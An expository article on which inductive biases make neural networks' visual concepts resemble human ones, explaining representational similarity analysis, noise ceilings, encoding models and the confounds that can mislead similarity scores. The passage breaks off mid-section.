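# Which inductive biases make a neural network's concepts resemble human ones

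## Concepts, inductive biases and where a bias can come from

An inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Every learner needs some bias, because no finite set of examples determines how to treat a new case. This is true of people, animals and artificial neural networks, the adjustable programs behind most image recognition today. Networks and people often generalise differently from the same examples, and researchers in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning want to know which biases would bring a network's concepts closer to human ones.

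The standard illustration comes from children's word learning. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed three-year-olds a small toy and said, "This is a dax." Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the toy as blue, wooden, U-shaped and about two inches square. The children then saw seven more toys. Some had the same shape in another size, some were cloth or sponge, and some matched the original in size and texture but not in shape. The single example did not settle which of these were daxes, because the word could mean U-shaped things, blue things, wooden things or small blue wooden things. According to a textbook figure from Macmillan, children most often extended the word to the object of the same shape, even when its size or surface differed.

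A three-year-old already knows many words, so her preference for shape may well come from earlier learning. It still counts as a bias when she sees the dax, because she didn't get it from that one example.

*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy world of sixteen objects, each red or blue, square or triangular, big or small, and striped or solid. If a learner is told that one of them is a dax, each of the other fifteen may or may not be one too, which leaves 2^15, or 32,768, possible meanings of the word. Five labelled examples still leave 2,048, and exactly half of those include any given unseen object. A learner with no bias could therefore only guess whether that object is a dax.

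In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins broaden the definition to include consistency. Mitchell's narrower definition is more useful for comparing networks with people, because the aim is to find out what a learner adds to its data.

Here, a concept is whatever a learner uses to treat different things as the same kind and to generalise to new cases. Philosophers usually require more. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) describes a concept as a mental representation that can figure in deliberate thought and recombine freely with others, so that anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. English speakers hear a sharp difference between "r" and "l" without needing a concept of either in this sense, and the categories of most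 vision networks are probably more like these speech categories than like the concepts used in thought. But Shea also notes that researchers who study animals often ask only whether behaviour generalises across a category, a looser standard by which a chick or a network can have a concept.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on one number. A representation is the pattern of activity that a stimulus produces in a network layer or a brain region. If a layer has 1,000 units, a photograph of a cup produces 1,000 numbers there, and that list is the layer's representation of the photograph. A photograph of another cup produces a different list. The network has a concept of a cup to the extent that it treats different cups alike, including cups that were not in its training set.

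### What an experimenter can change

Someone who wants to trace a network's preference to its source can vary the architecture, the initial weights, the training objective and the training images.

A network's architecture specifies which units connect to which and which connections share weights. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. This design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, so the network learns just as well if the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same way. With enough units it can approximate any function, so its limits depend more on which function training finds than on which functions it could compute.

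A convolutional network builds in more assumptions. It uses filters, which are small grids of weights, often three by three. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. The total is large where the patch matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The network applies the same filter at every other position. Pooling then replaces neighbouring responses with their average or maximum, so that small shifts matter less. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones and respond to combinations of edges, then to larger parts. This design treats nearby pixels as belonging together and a pattern as meaning the same thing wherever it appears. It has no similar assumption about rotation, so an upside-down cup may produce quite a different response.

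A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how to relate them to each other. Bencomo and colleagues' transformers divide an image of 32 by 32 pixels into 64 patches of 4 by 4. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position, since nothing else in the architecture records the order of the patches. Then, for each patch, it computes how much weight to give every other patch and mixes their contents using those weights, an operation called attention. Opposite corners of the image can influence each other in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers to connect them. A transformer starts with weaker assumptions about space than a convolutional network, so it has to learn more from its training.

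Initial weights are the values from which training starts. They are usually random, but they can also come from earlier training, in which case they carry over what the network learned before. In earlier work that Bencomo and colleagues cite, a network with specially prepared initial weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with random initial weights needed about 20,000. In their own experiments, Bencomo and colleagues found that such preparation shrinks many of the differences between architectures.

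The training objective is the quantity that training improves. After each batch of images, a program works out how a small change in each weight would affect that quantity, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. In supervised learning, the objective is agreement with human labels, such as "cup" or "terrier", and the network's error is the mismatch between its answer and the label. The labels also determine which differences between images matter. A network that has to tell 100 breeds of dog apart must keep details that a network trained to label them all "dog" can discard.

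Self-supervised learning trains a network without human labels, using a task made from the images themselves. One common version trains the network to give similar representations to two altered views of a photograph, such as a crop and a recoloured copy. The network could do this by giving every image the same representation, which would be useless, so these methods add something to prevent it, such as a penalty when the representations of two different photographs are too close. The choice of alterations also affects what the network learns. If a photograph and its recoloured copy must match, the network learns to discard colour. Another version of self-supervised learning hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in.

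Training images are data rather than a bias, but they belong with the other ingredients because they can produce the same preference. Suppose that every mug in a training set is white and every bowl is blue. A network can sort them equally well by colour or by shape, and its bias decides which it uses. If blue mugs and white bowls are added, colour no longer separates the two groups, and a network that learns the task has to use shape or something that goes with it. On a later test it may behave exactly like a network with a built-in preference for shape. The two can be told apart by retraining both designs from their original starting weights on white mugs and blue bowls only, because the one with the built-in preference will still go by shape.

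### Innate and early

Claims about human biases raise the same problem, usually as claims that something is innate. In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, the philosopher Mark Cain describes a nativist about some body of knowledge as someone who thinks it is part of the individual's initial state or develops from that state without input from the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* reviews four rival definitions, finds shortcomings in each, and discusses a proposal to drop the distinction from science altogether. For comparing networks with infants, it is enough to use "innate" to mean present without experience and "early" to mean present soon after birth.

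People often confuse appearing early with being innate. Early appearance is evidence for innateness, and Cain sets out the argument that if an ability routinely appears before a child could plausibly have had the experiences needed to learn it, it must be innate. The weak point is judging what is plausible, because a four-month-old has spent many hundreds of hours with her eyes open, and nobody knows in advance how much a good learner could extract from them. Innate traits can also appear late, as puberty does.

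Researchers can test a network before it sees its first training image, when its behavior comes only from its architecture and initial weights. They can't test human infants before any visual experience, so experiments on newly hatched animals are very important to this subject because the experimenter can control everything the animal sees.

### Three senses of "human-like"

A network can resemble humans in its choices on test items, in its similarity structure or in the geometry of its activity. A paper's title often suggests all three when the paper claims only one.

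The simplest way to compare a network's choices with people's is to measure the share of items on which it gives the answer that people give. This differs from accuracy, the share it gets right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) scores the two separately and finds that they diverge. In its test with silhouettes, the target is the most common answer among ten observers, whatever the picture shows. If most people mistake a bear's outline for a dog's, a network that answers "dog" gains in agreement and loses in accuracy.

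A stricter test is whether the network and people fail on the same items. Two respondents who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so raw agreement overstates how similar their errors are. The usual correction is κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). If the two agree on 91% of items, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

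Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, make the corresponding distinction between human-level and human-like. They gave items from nine language benchmarks to 117 people, whose answers matched the benchmarks' "correct" answers only 69.7% of the time on average. A model that scored perfectly on those benchmarks would therefore not be very human-like.

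A learner's similarity structure is the pattern of which things it treats as similar and which as different. Researchers can measure it in people by showing them many sets of three pictures and asking them to pick the odd one out in each set. A network represents each picture as a list of numbers, so researchers can measure its similarity structure by calculating the distance between the lists for each pair of pictures.

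The remaining sense uses brain activity instead of people's judgments. A network resembles people in this sense to the extent that pictures that produce similar activity in some part of the visual system also produce similar activity in the network. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares its networks separately with human brain scans, electrode recordings from macaques and human similarity judgments. An invented case shows why it makes sense to keep these comparisons separate.

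A network can name every picture in a test exactly as people do, mistakes included, without sharing their similarity structure. Suppose each category forms a tight cluster inside the network, and the name given to a picture depends only on which cluster it falls into. The distances between clusters then don't affect the names. Say the distance from mugs to fire engines is 0.2, from mugs to bowls 0.9 and from bowls to fire engines 0.8. Asked to pick the odd one out of a mug, a bowl and a fire engine, people choose the fire engine, but by these distances it would be the bowl.

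Real networks show this kind of split too. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analysed scores from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares vision networks with brain recordings and behaviour. Across 80 networks and 69 measures of likeness, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. The top two networks in the overall ranking came 71st and 75th on the neural measures. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since two unreliable measures of the same thing also correlate weakly. Ahlert and colleagues say that their interpretation assumes the measures are sound. Even so, a high score for one kind of likeness is weak evidence of a high score for another.

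### Why people who build AI systems care

An instruction generalises as intended only if its terms refer to the same things for the system as for its users. On this basis, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values. One of their examples is an image classifier that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. Such a system could apply the rule "never harm a wolf" to snow. The *Human inductive biases* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, estimates that only about four full-time researchers work on the problem under that heading. They hope that understanding how humans learn trust and honesty might help future systems learn them too.

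*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same people, models the argument formally. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, but she buys her coffee at the fast-food place because the only route to the bakery goes through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked. An observer who assumes that she knows every route concludes that she likes fast food. In simulations of such cases, a program that inferred only preferences got them wrong with high confidence, while one that also inferred how the person understood the map got them right. This is good evidence that a system needs a model of human concepts, but weaker evidence that it must think in those concepts itself, because the successful program's own map included the route through the unlocked building.

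Others doubt that human-like representations are needed, or even wanted. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, describe a U-shaped result in which networks whose representations matched human ones very well or very badly learned new tasks from fewer examples than those in between. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment*, object to fitting AI systems to observed human behaviour before deployment, arguing that this builds in human-centred biases and narrows what the systems could discover. They accept adjustments based on such observations after deployment. They focus on behaviour and preferences more than representations, but their objection also applies to a network meant to find patterns that people miss.

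The problem in the wolf and snow example remains despite both objections. A system can learn quickly from few examples without learning what the user meant, and a system built for discovery still has to follow instructions. For that purpose, the system and the user need to sort new cases the same way. Similarity structure and brain-like geometry matter to the extent that they predict how untested cases will be sorted.

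## Comparing a network with people by similarity structure

A network's units don't correspond one to one with the neurons in a brain, so their activity can't be compared directly. Two people's brains pose the same problem, since they don't even have the same number of neurons. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, avoids this problem by comparing relations between pictures. A researcher measures how different a cat and a car are inside the network and how different they are in the human data, then repeats this for every other pair of pictures. Each system then has a dissimilarity matrix, a table of how different its representations of each pair are. The two tables have the same rows and columns, whatever kind of measurement produced the numbers.

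Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini set out the method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues used it early on to compare species in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (2008). They showed the same 92 pictures to two monkeys and four people. They recorded from 674 single neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of ventral visual cortex, and scanned the same region in the people with fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. The two species' dissimilarities correlated at 0.49, even though one set of measurements came from spikes in single cells and the other from blood oxygen around many thousands of cells.

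Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) applied RSA to deep networks in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, and Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) released software for it in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. Datasets have since grown from dozens of pictures to tens of thousands, and public benchmarks such as Brain-Score rank networks on many measures at once.

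### From pictures to a score

The researcher's choice of pictures limits what the score can mean. With ten animals and ten vehicles, 100 of the 190 pairs contain one of each, so a network that only separates animals from vehicles will score well. In the comparison of monkeys and people, the correlation was 0.51 among animate objects but only 0.20 among inanimate ones. A researcher interested in mugs and bowls should include many kinds of household object and also compute the score within that group.

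The network and the people then see the same pictures. The researcher records the activity of every unit in each network layer being studied. A brain region's activity pattern has one number per electrode or per voxel, a block of tissue about two millimetres across. Some electrodes and voxels carry mostly noise and can be excluded. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* used only macaque electrodes whose responses to repeated showings of the same pictures correlated above 0.3 on average. Such a filter mustn't use the network's predictions, because it would then keep whichever electrodes the network happened to fit.

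The dissimilarity of two pictures i and j is usually one minus the Pearson correlation between their patterns:

d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The dissimilarity between two activity patterns is 0 if they rise and fall together, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are exactly opposite. The overall level of activity makes no difference, so if a cat produces the activities 4, 1, 3 and 0 in four units and a dog produces 5, 2, 4 and 1, their dissimilarity is 0.

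Correlation distance can mislead when a region barely responds. If two pictures both evoke almost no response, their patterns are mostly noise. The noise in one pattern doesn't correlate with the noise in the other, so the dissimilarity comes out near 1 even though the region doesn't distinguish the pictures. In general, random error tends to make distances too large. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, points out that this rarely matters if only the order of the dissimilarities counts. That holds when the noise is about equal for every picture, but the order can change if some pictures have noisier measurements than others.

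To correct for errors in the recordings, researchers show each picture several times and split the data into parts. They multiply the difference between two patterns in one part by the same difference in another, so that the independent errors cancel on average. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues used a distance of this type for their fMRI data in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (2021).

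Researchers then correlate the two matrices. Each pair appears twice in a matrix, once above the diagonal and once below, so they use only one half. They usually use Spearman's correlation, which replaces the dissimilarities with their ranks, because nobody knows how a distance in a network should translate into a distance in fMRI data. Comparing ranks assumes only that the order should be the same.

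### A worked example

Four pictures, of a cat, a dog, a car and a lorry, form six pairs. The table gives invented dissimilarities for people and two networks, with ranks in brackets from 1 (most similar) to 6 (least similar).

| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.20 (1) | 0.1 (1) | 0.8 (5) |
| cat–car | 0.90 (5) | 0.6 (4) | 0.1 (1) |
| cat–lorry | 0.95 (6) | 0.7 (5) | 0.7 (4) |
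| dog–car | 0.85 (3) | 0.5 (3) | 0.6 (3) |
| dog–lorry | 0.88 (4) | 0.8 (6) | 0.2 (2) |
| car–lorry | 0.30 (2) | 0.3 (2) | 0.9 (6) |

When no ranks are tied, Spearman's correlation for n pairs is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. For Network A the squared differences sum to 6, which gives 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. For Network B they sum to 56, which gives −0.6.

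Network A groups the animals together and the vehicles together, as people do. It differs from people mainly in placing the dog furthest from the lorry. Network B represents the cat and the car as nearly the same, and also the dog and the lorry. It would do this if it grouped by colour and the cat and car were black while the dog and lorry were white.

A third network might distinguish only animals from vehicles, giving both within-group pairs one low value and the other four pairs one high value. Its Spearman correlation with people, using average ranks for the ties, is also 0.83. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte recommend Kendall's tau-a in such cases. To compute it, the researcher takes the six dissimilarities two at a time, which makes 15 comparisons, and checks whether the network and people agree on which is larger. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements,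 divided by 15, so ties add nothing. Network A agrees on 13 and disagrees on 2, so it scores 11/15, or 0.73. The animal-or-vehicle network agrees on 8 and ties on the other 7, so it scores 8/15, or 0.53.

### Layers, noise and error bars

A network has many layers, and the researcher must choose which one to compare with people. Choosing the layer that scores highest on the final data inflates the result, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. This also favours deep networks, which have more layers to choose from. Storrs and colleagues took 8 candidate layers from one network and 103 from another, so choosing this way would have given the second many more chances to score well by luck.

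The solution is to choose the layer on one set of pictures and report its score on another. For human similarity judgments, *Extremely coarse learning objectives* used 370 object concepts to choose the layer and 1,484 to report the score. The chosen layer can still differ between training runs. In three runs of the same 1,000-class network, one led to a later layer than the others, and the scores spread out. When runs differ widely, it helps to check whether they used the same layer.

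The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could reach given the noise in the human data. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing people with each other. The lower bound is the average correlation between each person's matrix and the mean matrix of everyone else. The upper bound uses the mean of everyone, including that person, which makes it slightly too high because the person's own noise is in both matrices. These bounds reflect real differences between people as well as measurement error.

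Dividing a network's score by the ceiling makes results from noisy and clean data easier to compare. In Storrs and colleagues' data, the squared ceiling was 0.16, equivalent to a correlation of 0.4. A network with a correlation of 0.2 would reach half the ceiling but account for only a quarter of the variance that any model could explain, because variance depends on the squared correlation. Papers use both conventions, so readers have to check which one a percentage is based on. Division can also mislead when the ceiling is low. A score of 0.04 under a ceiling of 0.05 becomes 80%, even though the region has almost no usable signal. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023) plots the ceiling on its graphs and leaves the scores undivided, which avoids both problems.

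Error bars come from bootstrap resampling. The researcher draws a new set of pictures at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the scores give the interval. The researcher has to draw pictures rather than pairs, because one strange photograph among 900 affects 899 pairs. If a picture appears twice in a draw, the researcher must also leave out its comparison with itself, which is 0 in both matrices and would inflate the agreement. To compare two networks, the researcher should score both on the same draws and look at the spread of the difference between their scores.

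Resampling pictures covers the question of whether the result would hold for other pictures shown to the same people. To generalise to other people as well, the researcher has to resample both. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, found that the obvious way of doing this counts the measurement noise three times. Let S be the variance due to the choice of people, C the variance due to the choice of pictures, and N the noise. The true variance is about S + C + N. Resampling people alone gives S + N, resampling pictures alone gives C + N, and resampling both gives S + C + 3N. Their correction combines the three:

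2[(S + N) + (C + N)] − (S + C + 3N) = S + C + N

If S, C and N are 1, 2 and 3, the uncorrected variance is 12 and the true variance is 6. The error bars would be about 1.4 times as wide as they should be, which is enough to hide a real difference between two networks.

Schütt and colleagues also warn against giving a score much weight just because it is significantly above zero. Pictures that look very alike tend to produce similar activity in almost any visual system, so most networks pass that test. Comparisons with other networks and with the noise ceiling are far more informative.

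### The main human and monkey data

The Natural Scenes Dataset contains fMRI recordings of the whole visual system from eight people. Each saw about 10,000 photographs of natural scenes while doing a continuous recognition task, reporting whether they had seen each picture before. Most of the pictures differ from person to person, and the comparison in *Extremely coarse learning objectives* used the 907 for which all eight had responses.

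These recordings can show how visual cortex arranges a wide range of scenes. They are less suited to single object concepts, because a photograph of a street contains cars, people and sky, so the distance between the responses to two street photographs isn't the distance between two kinds of object. The task also didn't require anyone to sort the pictures, so a distinction in the activity may not affect how the person groups things.

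The THINGS odd-one-out judgments are closer to concepts. People saw three pictures and chose the odd one out, which marked the other two as the most similar pair. About 12,000 people made some 4.7 million choices covering 1,854 object concepts. That is a small sample of the more than a billion possible sets of three, so the collectors fitted a model that describes each concept with 66 numbers and uses them to predict people's choices. Later studies calculate the human dissimilarity matrix from these numbers, so the matrix is itself a model's output.

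Pooling thousands of people's judgments gives a good picture of what they share but hides how they differ. The published matrix isn't divided by person, so researchers can't use it to calculate the usual noise ceiling, and error bars based on it cover only the uncertainty from the choice of concepts. Each concept is also a single point, so the data can show that people find mugs more like bowls than like fire engines, but not whether they would accept an oddly shaped object as a mug. People may also judge objects by what they know about them, such as what they are for, as well as by what they see.

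In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (2023), Hebart and colleagues compared the judgment matrix with fMRI patterns across the brain and found the closest match in ventral temporal and lateral occipital areas, which support object recognition. Recordings of the brain's magnetic field showed a match as early as 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared. That is probably too early for much deliberate thought, so people's odd-one-out choices seem to come at least partly from fast visual processing.

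The macaque data come from the THINGS Ventral-stream Spiking Dataset. It contains the responses of two monkeys to more than 22,000 pictures of objects, recorded through electrodes at three stages of ventral visual cortex. Each electrode picks up spikes from a few neighbouring neurons, so it measures neural activity far more directly than fMRI does. The monkeys saw most of the pictures once and another 100 pictures 30 times each, which lets researchers work out how reliable each electrode is.

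Schütt and colleagues note that two animals are too few to support statistical claims about macaques in general. A claim about people also requires generalizing from macaques to humans. The earlier comparison between species supports this for broad groups such as animals, faces and bodies. The support is much weaker for man-made objects, where the correlation was 0.23. Monkeys may respond to the shapes of these objects, such as a toaster, but they have no reason to have concepts of them. The comparison gives no support for differences among human faces, where the correlation was about zero.

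Odd-one-out judgments are the best starting point for testing a claim about human concepts. Brain recordings can then show whether the network's similarity structure also resembles that of visual processing.

### Encoding models

An encoding model is a fitted linear map that predicts brain responses from network activity. Let X be a table of network activity with one row per picture and one column per unit, and let Y be a table of brain responses with one row per picture and one column per voxel. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, look for the table of weights W that minimises

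‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called ridge regression. Without the penalty, a layer with more units than there are pictures could fit the brain responses perfectly, including their noise. Raugel and colleagues tried ten values of λ between 1 and 100 million and chose among them by cross-validation, fitting the weights on part of the data and testing them on the rest. The final score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to pictures not used in the fit.

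The reported score depends heavily on how a paper summarises these correlations. Raugel and colleagues' largest network scored 0.09 averaged over voxels and 0.45 at the best voxel. They also sometimes divide by the highest score obtained, so that the curve peaks at 1. This is unrelated to dividing by a noise ceiling, although both procedures produce a "normalised" score.

Refitting lets the researcher give some of the network's features more weight and others less. This helps when the network has what Storrs and colleagues call "the right features in the wrong proportions". For example, two networks may both detect edges at every angle, but most of one network's units may respond to a single angle. Their dissimilarity matrices would differ a lot, but a linear map could correct the imbalance.

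The same freedom could give Network B a high score. Suppose 95 of its 100 units respond to colour and 5 to whether something is an animal. Colour dominates its dissimilarities, which explains the −0.6. A regression can give the colour units weights near zero and the animal units large weights, and then predict brain responses quite well. The high score would correctly show that the network contains the distinction between animals and vehicles, but not that the network relies on it. Without the reweighting, Network B would still group the black cat with the black car.

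RSA without refitting is usually the better choice for finding out which biases make a network's concepts more human-like. How a network generalises depends on the weight it gives its features, and refitting replaces that weighting with one taken from the brain data. For comparing networks trained on different images, Storrs and colleagues similarly recommend omitting fitting if the question is whether visual experience explains the mix of features in the brain, and using it if the question is how complex the features in a particular region are. In their data, nine quite different networks did about equally well after training and fitting.

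Encoding models have an advantage over RSA when the measurement distorts the proportions of different features. A voxel averages over many neurons, so some features may be more prominent in fMRI data than in the brain. Schütt and colleagues simulated fMRI data from a known network layer, and some comparisons that ignored this averaging consistently identified the wrong layer. Encoding models also give a separate score for every voxel, which helps map where in the brain a network fits. But they need far more data than plain RSA, which fits no weights and can work with 92 pictures. *Extremely coarse learning objectives* retained 2,415 to 4,834 voxels per person, so the map from 4,096 features to those voxels has roughly 10 to 20 million weights, fitted on 8,000 to 9,000 pictures.

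A compromise is to reweight features within RSA. Storrs and colleagues reduced each layer to 100 components, fitted one weight to each, and tested the resulting matrix on people and pictures left out of the fit. This can partly correct the proportions with far fewer free parameters.

When the data allow it, using both RSA and encoding models can show where a network's advantage comes from. *Extremely coarse learning objectives* includes networks trained to sort photographs into eight broad classes instead of 1,000 narrow ones. Some of these matched or beat the 1,000-class network in similarity to human visual cortex when measured by RSA. The eight-class networks only came close when measured by encoding models, and coarse networks needed 32 classes to match the 1,000-class network. Part of the coarse networks' advantage under RSA therefore probably comes from how strongly they weight their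 features, since the advantage shrinks when a regression can reweight them.

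## Checking what a similarity score shows

Suppose a researcher trains two networks that differ in one ingredient, such as the training images, and one gets a higher RSA score than the other. A paper might conclude that the ingredient made the network's concepts more human-like. That conclusion depends on three steps:

1. The network's dissimilarity matrix matches the human one.
2. Matching matrices indicate that the network and people use the same features of the pictures.
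3. The ingredient that raised the match therefore made the network's concepts more human-like.

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues criticise calling deep networks the best models of biological vision on the grounds that they predict human errors and brain activity well. Their main complaint is that most of the supporting studies don't manipulate any variables. Researchers measure how well a network predicts human responses to a set of natural photographs, but they can't tell which property of the photographs made the predictions succeed.

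A high similarity score may hold only for the pictures in the study. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 convolutional networks with fMRI data from people viewing pictures of real things, such as cats, chairs and houses, and of artificial objects. They counted a network as fully capturing a brain region if its score reached the lower bound of the noise ceiling. In one experiment with ordinary photographs, three networks met this standard for the earliest visual areas, but none met it for the later areas that support object recognition. With the artificial objects, none met it for the early areas and only one did for the later ones. Each experiment had six or ten participants, and eight categories give only 28 pairs, so the result for any single network is uncertain. Still, the failures with artificial objects recurred across shallow,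 deep and recurrent designs.

### Confounded pictures

The second step fails when two features of the pictures occur together. In the earlier example with a cat, a dog, a car and a lorry, suppose both animals stand on grass and both vehicles on tarmac. A network that responds only to the background gives a dissimilarity of 0 to the two animals, 0 to the two vehicles and 1 to the other four pairs. Its Spearman correlation with people is 0.83, the same as for the network that distinguishes animals from vehicles.

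New photographs, with the cat and the car on grass and the dog and the lorry on tarmac, would distinguish the two networks. If people's judgments stay the same, the background network's score falls to −0.41, while the other network's stays at 0.83.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) deliberately created this problem in real networks. They trained one network normally on small photographs from ten categories, then trained others on copies in which the position of a single added pixel indicated the category. In one version, they placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the normal network's representations also had pixels far apart in the picture.

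The pixel-trained networks classified marked photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on unmarked ones, so they had learned almost nothing useful about the objects. Yet when the arrangement of pixel positions matched the normal network's distances, their RSA scores with that network on marked photographs were about as high as those between two normally trained networks. The scores were much lower when the positions were unrelated to those distances.

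Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, using a small patch in place of the pixel. The monkeys had seen the pictures without patches, but networks that relied entirely on the patch still matched the recordings as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

These experiments prove that a similarity score can be high even when the features are completely different. They don't show how often this happens, because Dujmović and colleagues chose the positions to produce the match. The researchers argue that it may be common because of how categories are organised. Cats and dogs resemble each other in colour and texture as well as shape, and they probably differ from aeroplanes and ships in all three. A network that used only texture could therefore reproduce much of the human matrix. This is a serious problem for any set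 of pictures that mixes animals with man-made things, but less so for a set of 50 kitchen tools.

Confounding can make even random networks look alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA on which 1 means a perfect match, to compare two random networks made by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained one. They scored 0.99 with each other, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version retrained on similar images. After the paper adjusted for how similar the pictures already were as inputs, the random pair scored 0.43, well below the other pair. Such an adjustment can only remove a confound that the researcher has thought of and can measure.

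### When equivalent networks look different

A low score can mislead too. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study tasks that stay the same when every stimulus is rotated. Their simplest network has four units that encode the direction of an arrow. Each unit responds most strongly to one direction, and these preferred directions are 90 degrees apart.

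If the units' preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, an arrow at 0 degrees activates one unit and an arrow at 90 degrees activates another. Multiplying the two patterns unit by unit and adding the products gives a similarity of 0. If all four preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, each arrow activates two units at about 0.71. Arrows 90 degrees apart share one of those units, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. A later layer can recover the arrow's direction perfectly in both cases. For a turn of φ degrees, up to 90, the similarity is sin φ × cos φ.

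Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same thing with pictures when they trained 1,000 networks to reconstruct a handwritten character at 180 different rotations. The more two networks differed in the arrangement of their preferred directions, the less their similarity matrices agreed (r = −0.91). How well a network reconstructed the character was almost uncorrelated with its arrangement (r = 0.03).

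The effect shrinks quickly as units are added. For n units, where n is a multiple of four, the similarity in the arrow example can vary by (2/n) × tan(π/n), or 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But training sometimes caused 15 units to line up in only four directions, which brought the variation back. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth say sensitivity to such differences isn't always a flaw, since a researcher may want to know whether each unit encodes one thing or a mixture. For ordinary photographs the problem is probably smaller than confounding, because an upside-down chair isn't equivalent to an upright one for most purposes. It is still a reason not to treat a low score as proof that two systems do different things.

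### Features that take up unequal shares

Even without confounded pictures, a matrix can hide features that a network depends on. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to give two answers about a list of 32 zeros and ones, each determined by a separate, independent feature. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even for new lists.

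The features nevertheless took up very different shares of the representation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the answers, while the hard one explained about 5%. Variance here is how much the units' activity changes across inputs.

Suppose that in a network that computes both features, a difference in the easy feature adds 10 to the squared distance between two inputs, and a difference in the hard feature adds 1. If half of all input pairs differ in each feature, independently, RSA gives a correlation of 0.995 with a network that represents only the easy feature, but just 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that trained networks that computed both features looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one,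 and very different from those that computed only the hard one.

This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and what they learn first tends to take up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature, and two networks that compute it differently can have quite different distances between their representations of the same inputs. Networks trained on the same hard tasks sometimes matched each other less well than they matched networks trained on easier tasks.

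This last result also affects the noise ceiling. If people compute something important in different ways, their brain activity will differ, and the ceiling will count that difference as noise. A network could then match people as well as they match each other while lacking something they all use.

For visual concepts, it matters whether a network favours colour, texture or shape. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report all three for objects in artificial images. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which add shortcuts that carry activity past some layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they learned it last. When the images contained three objects and the task included comparing two of them, both designs favoured colour and texture over shape.

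An architecture can therefore raise or lower an RSA score by changing how strongly it represents shape, even when every network can identify shape correctly. Such a change may affect what the network learns next, but finding it is less significant than finding that one network has a concept of shape and another lacks it.

### The same function with different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically how far a network's representation can vary while its answers stay the same. They study linear networks with two layers of weights. The first table of weights, W₁, turns an input x into the hidden representation W₁x, and the second, W₂, turns that into the output:

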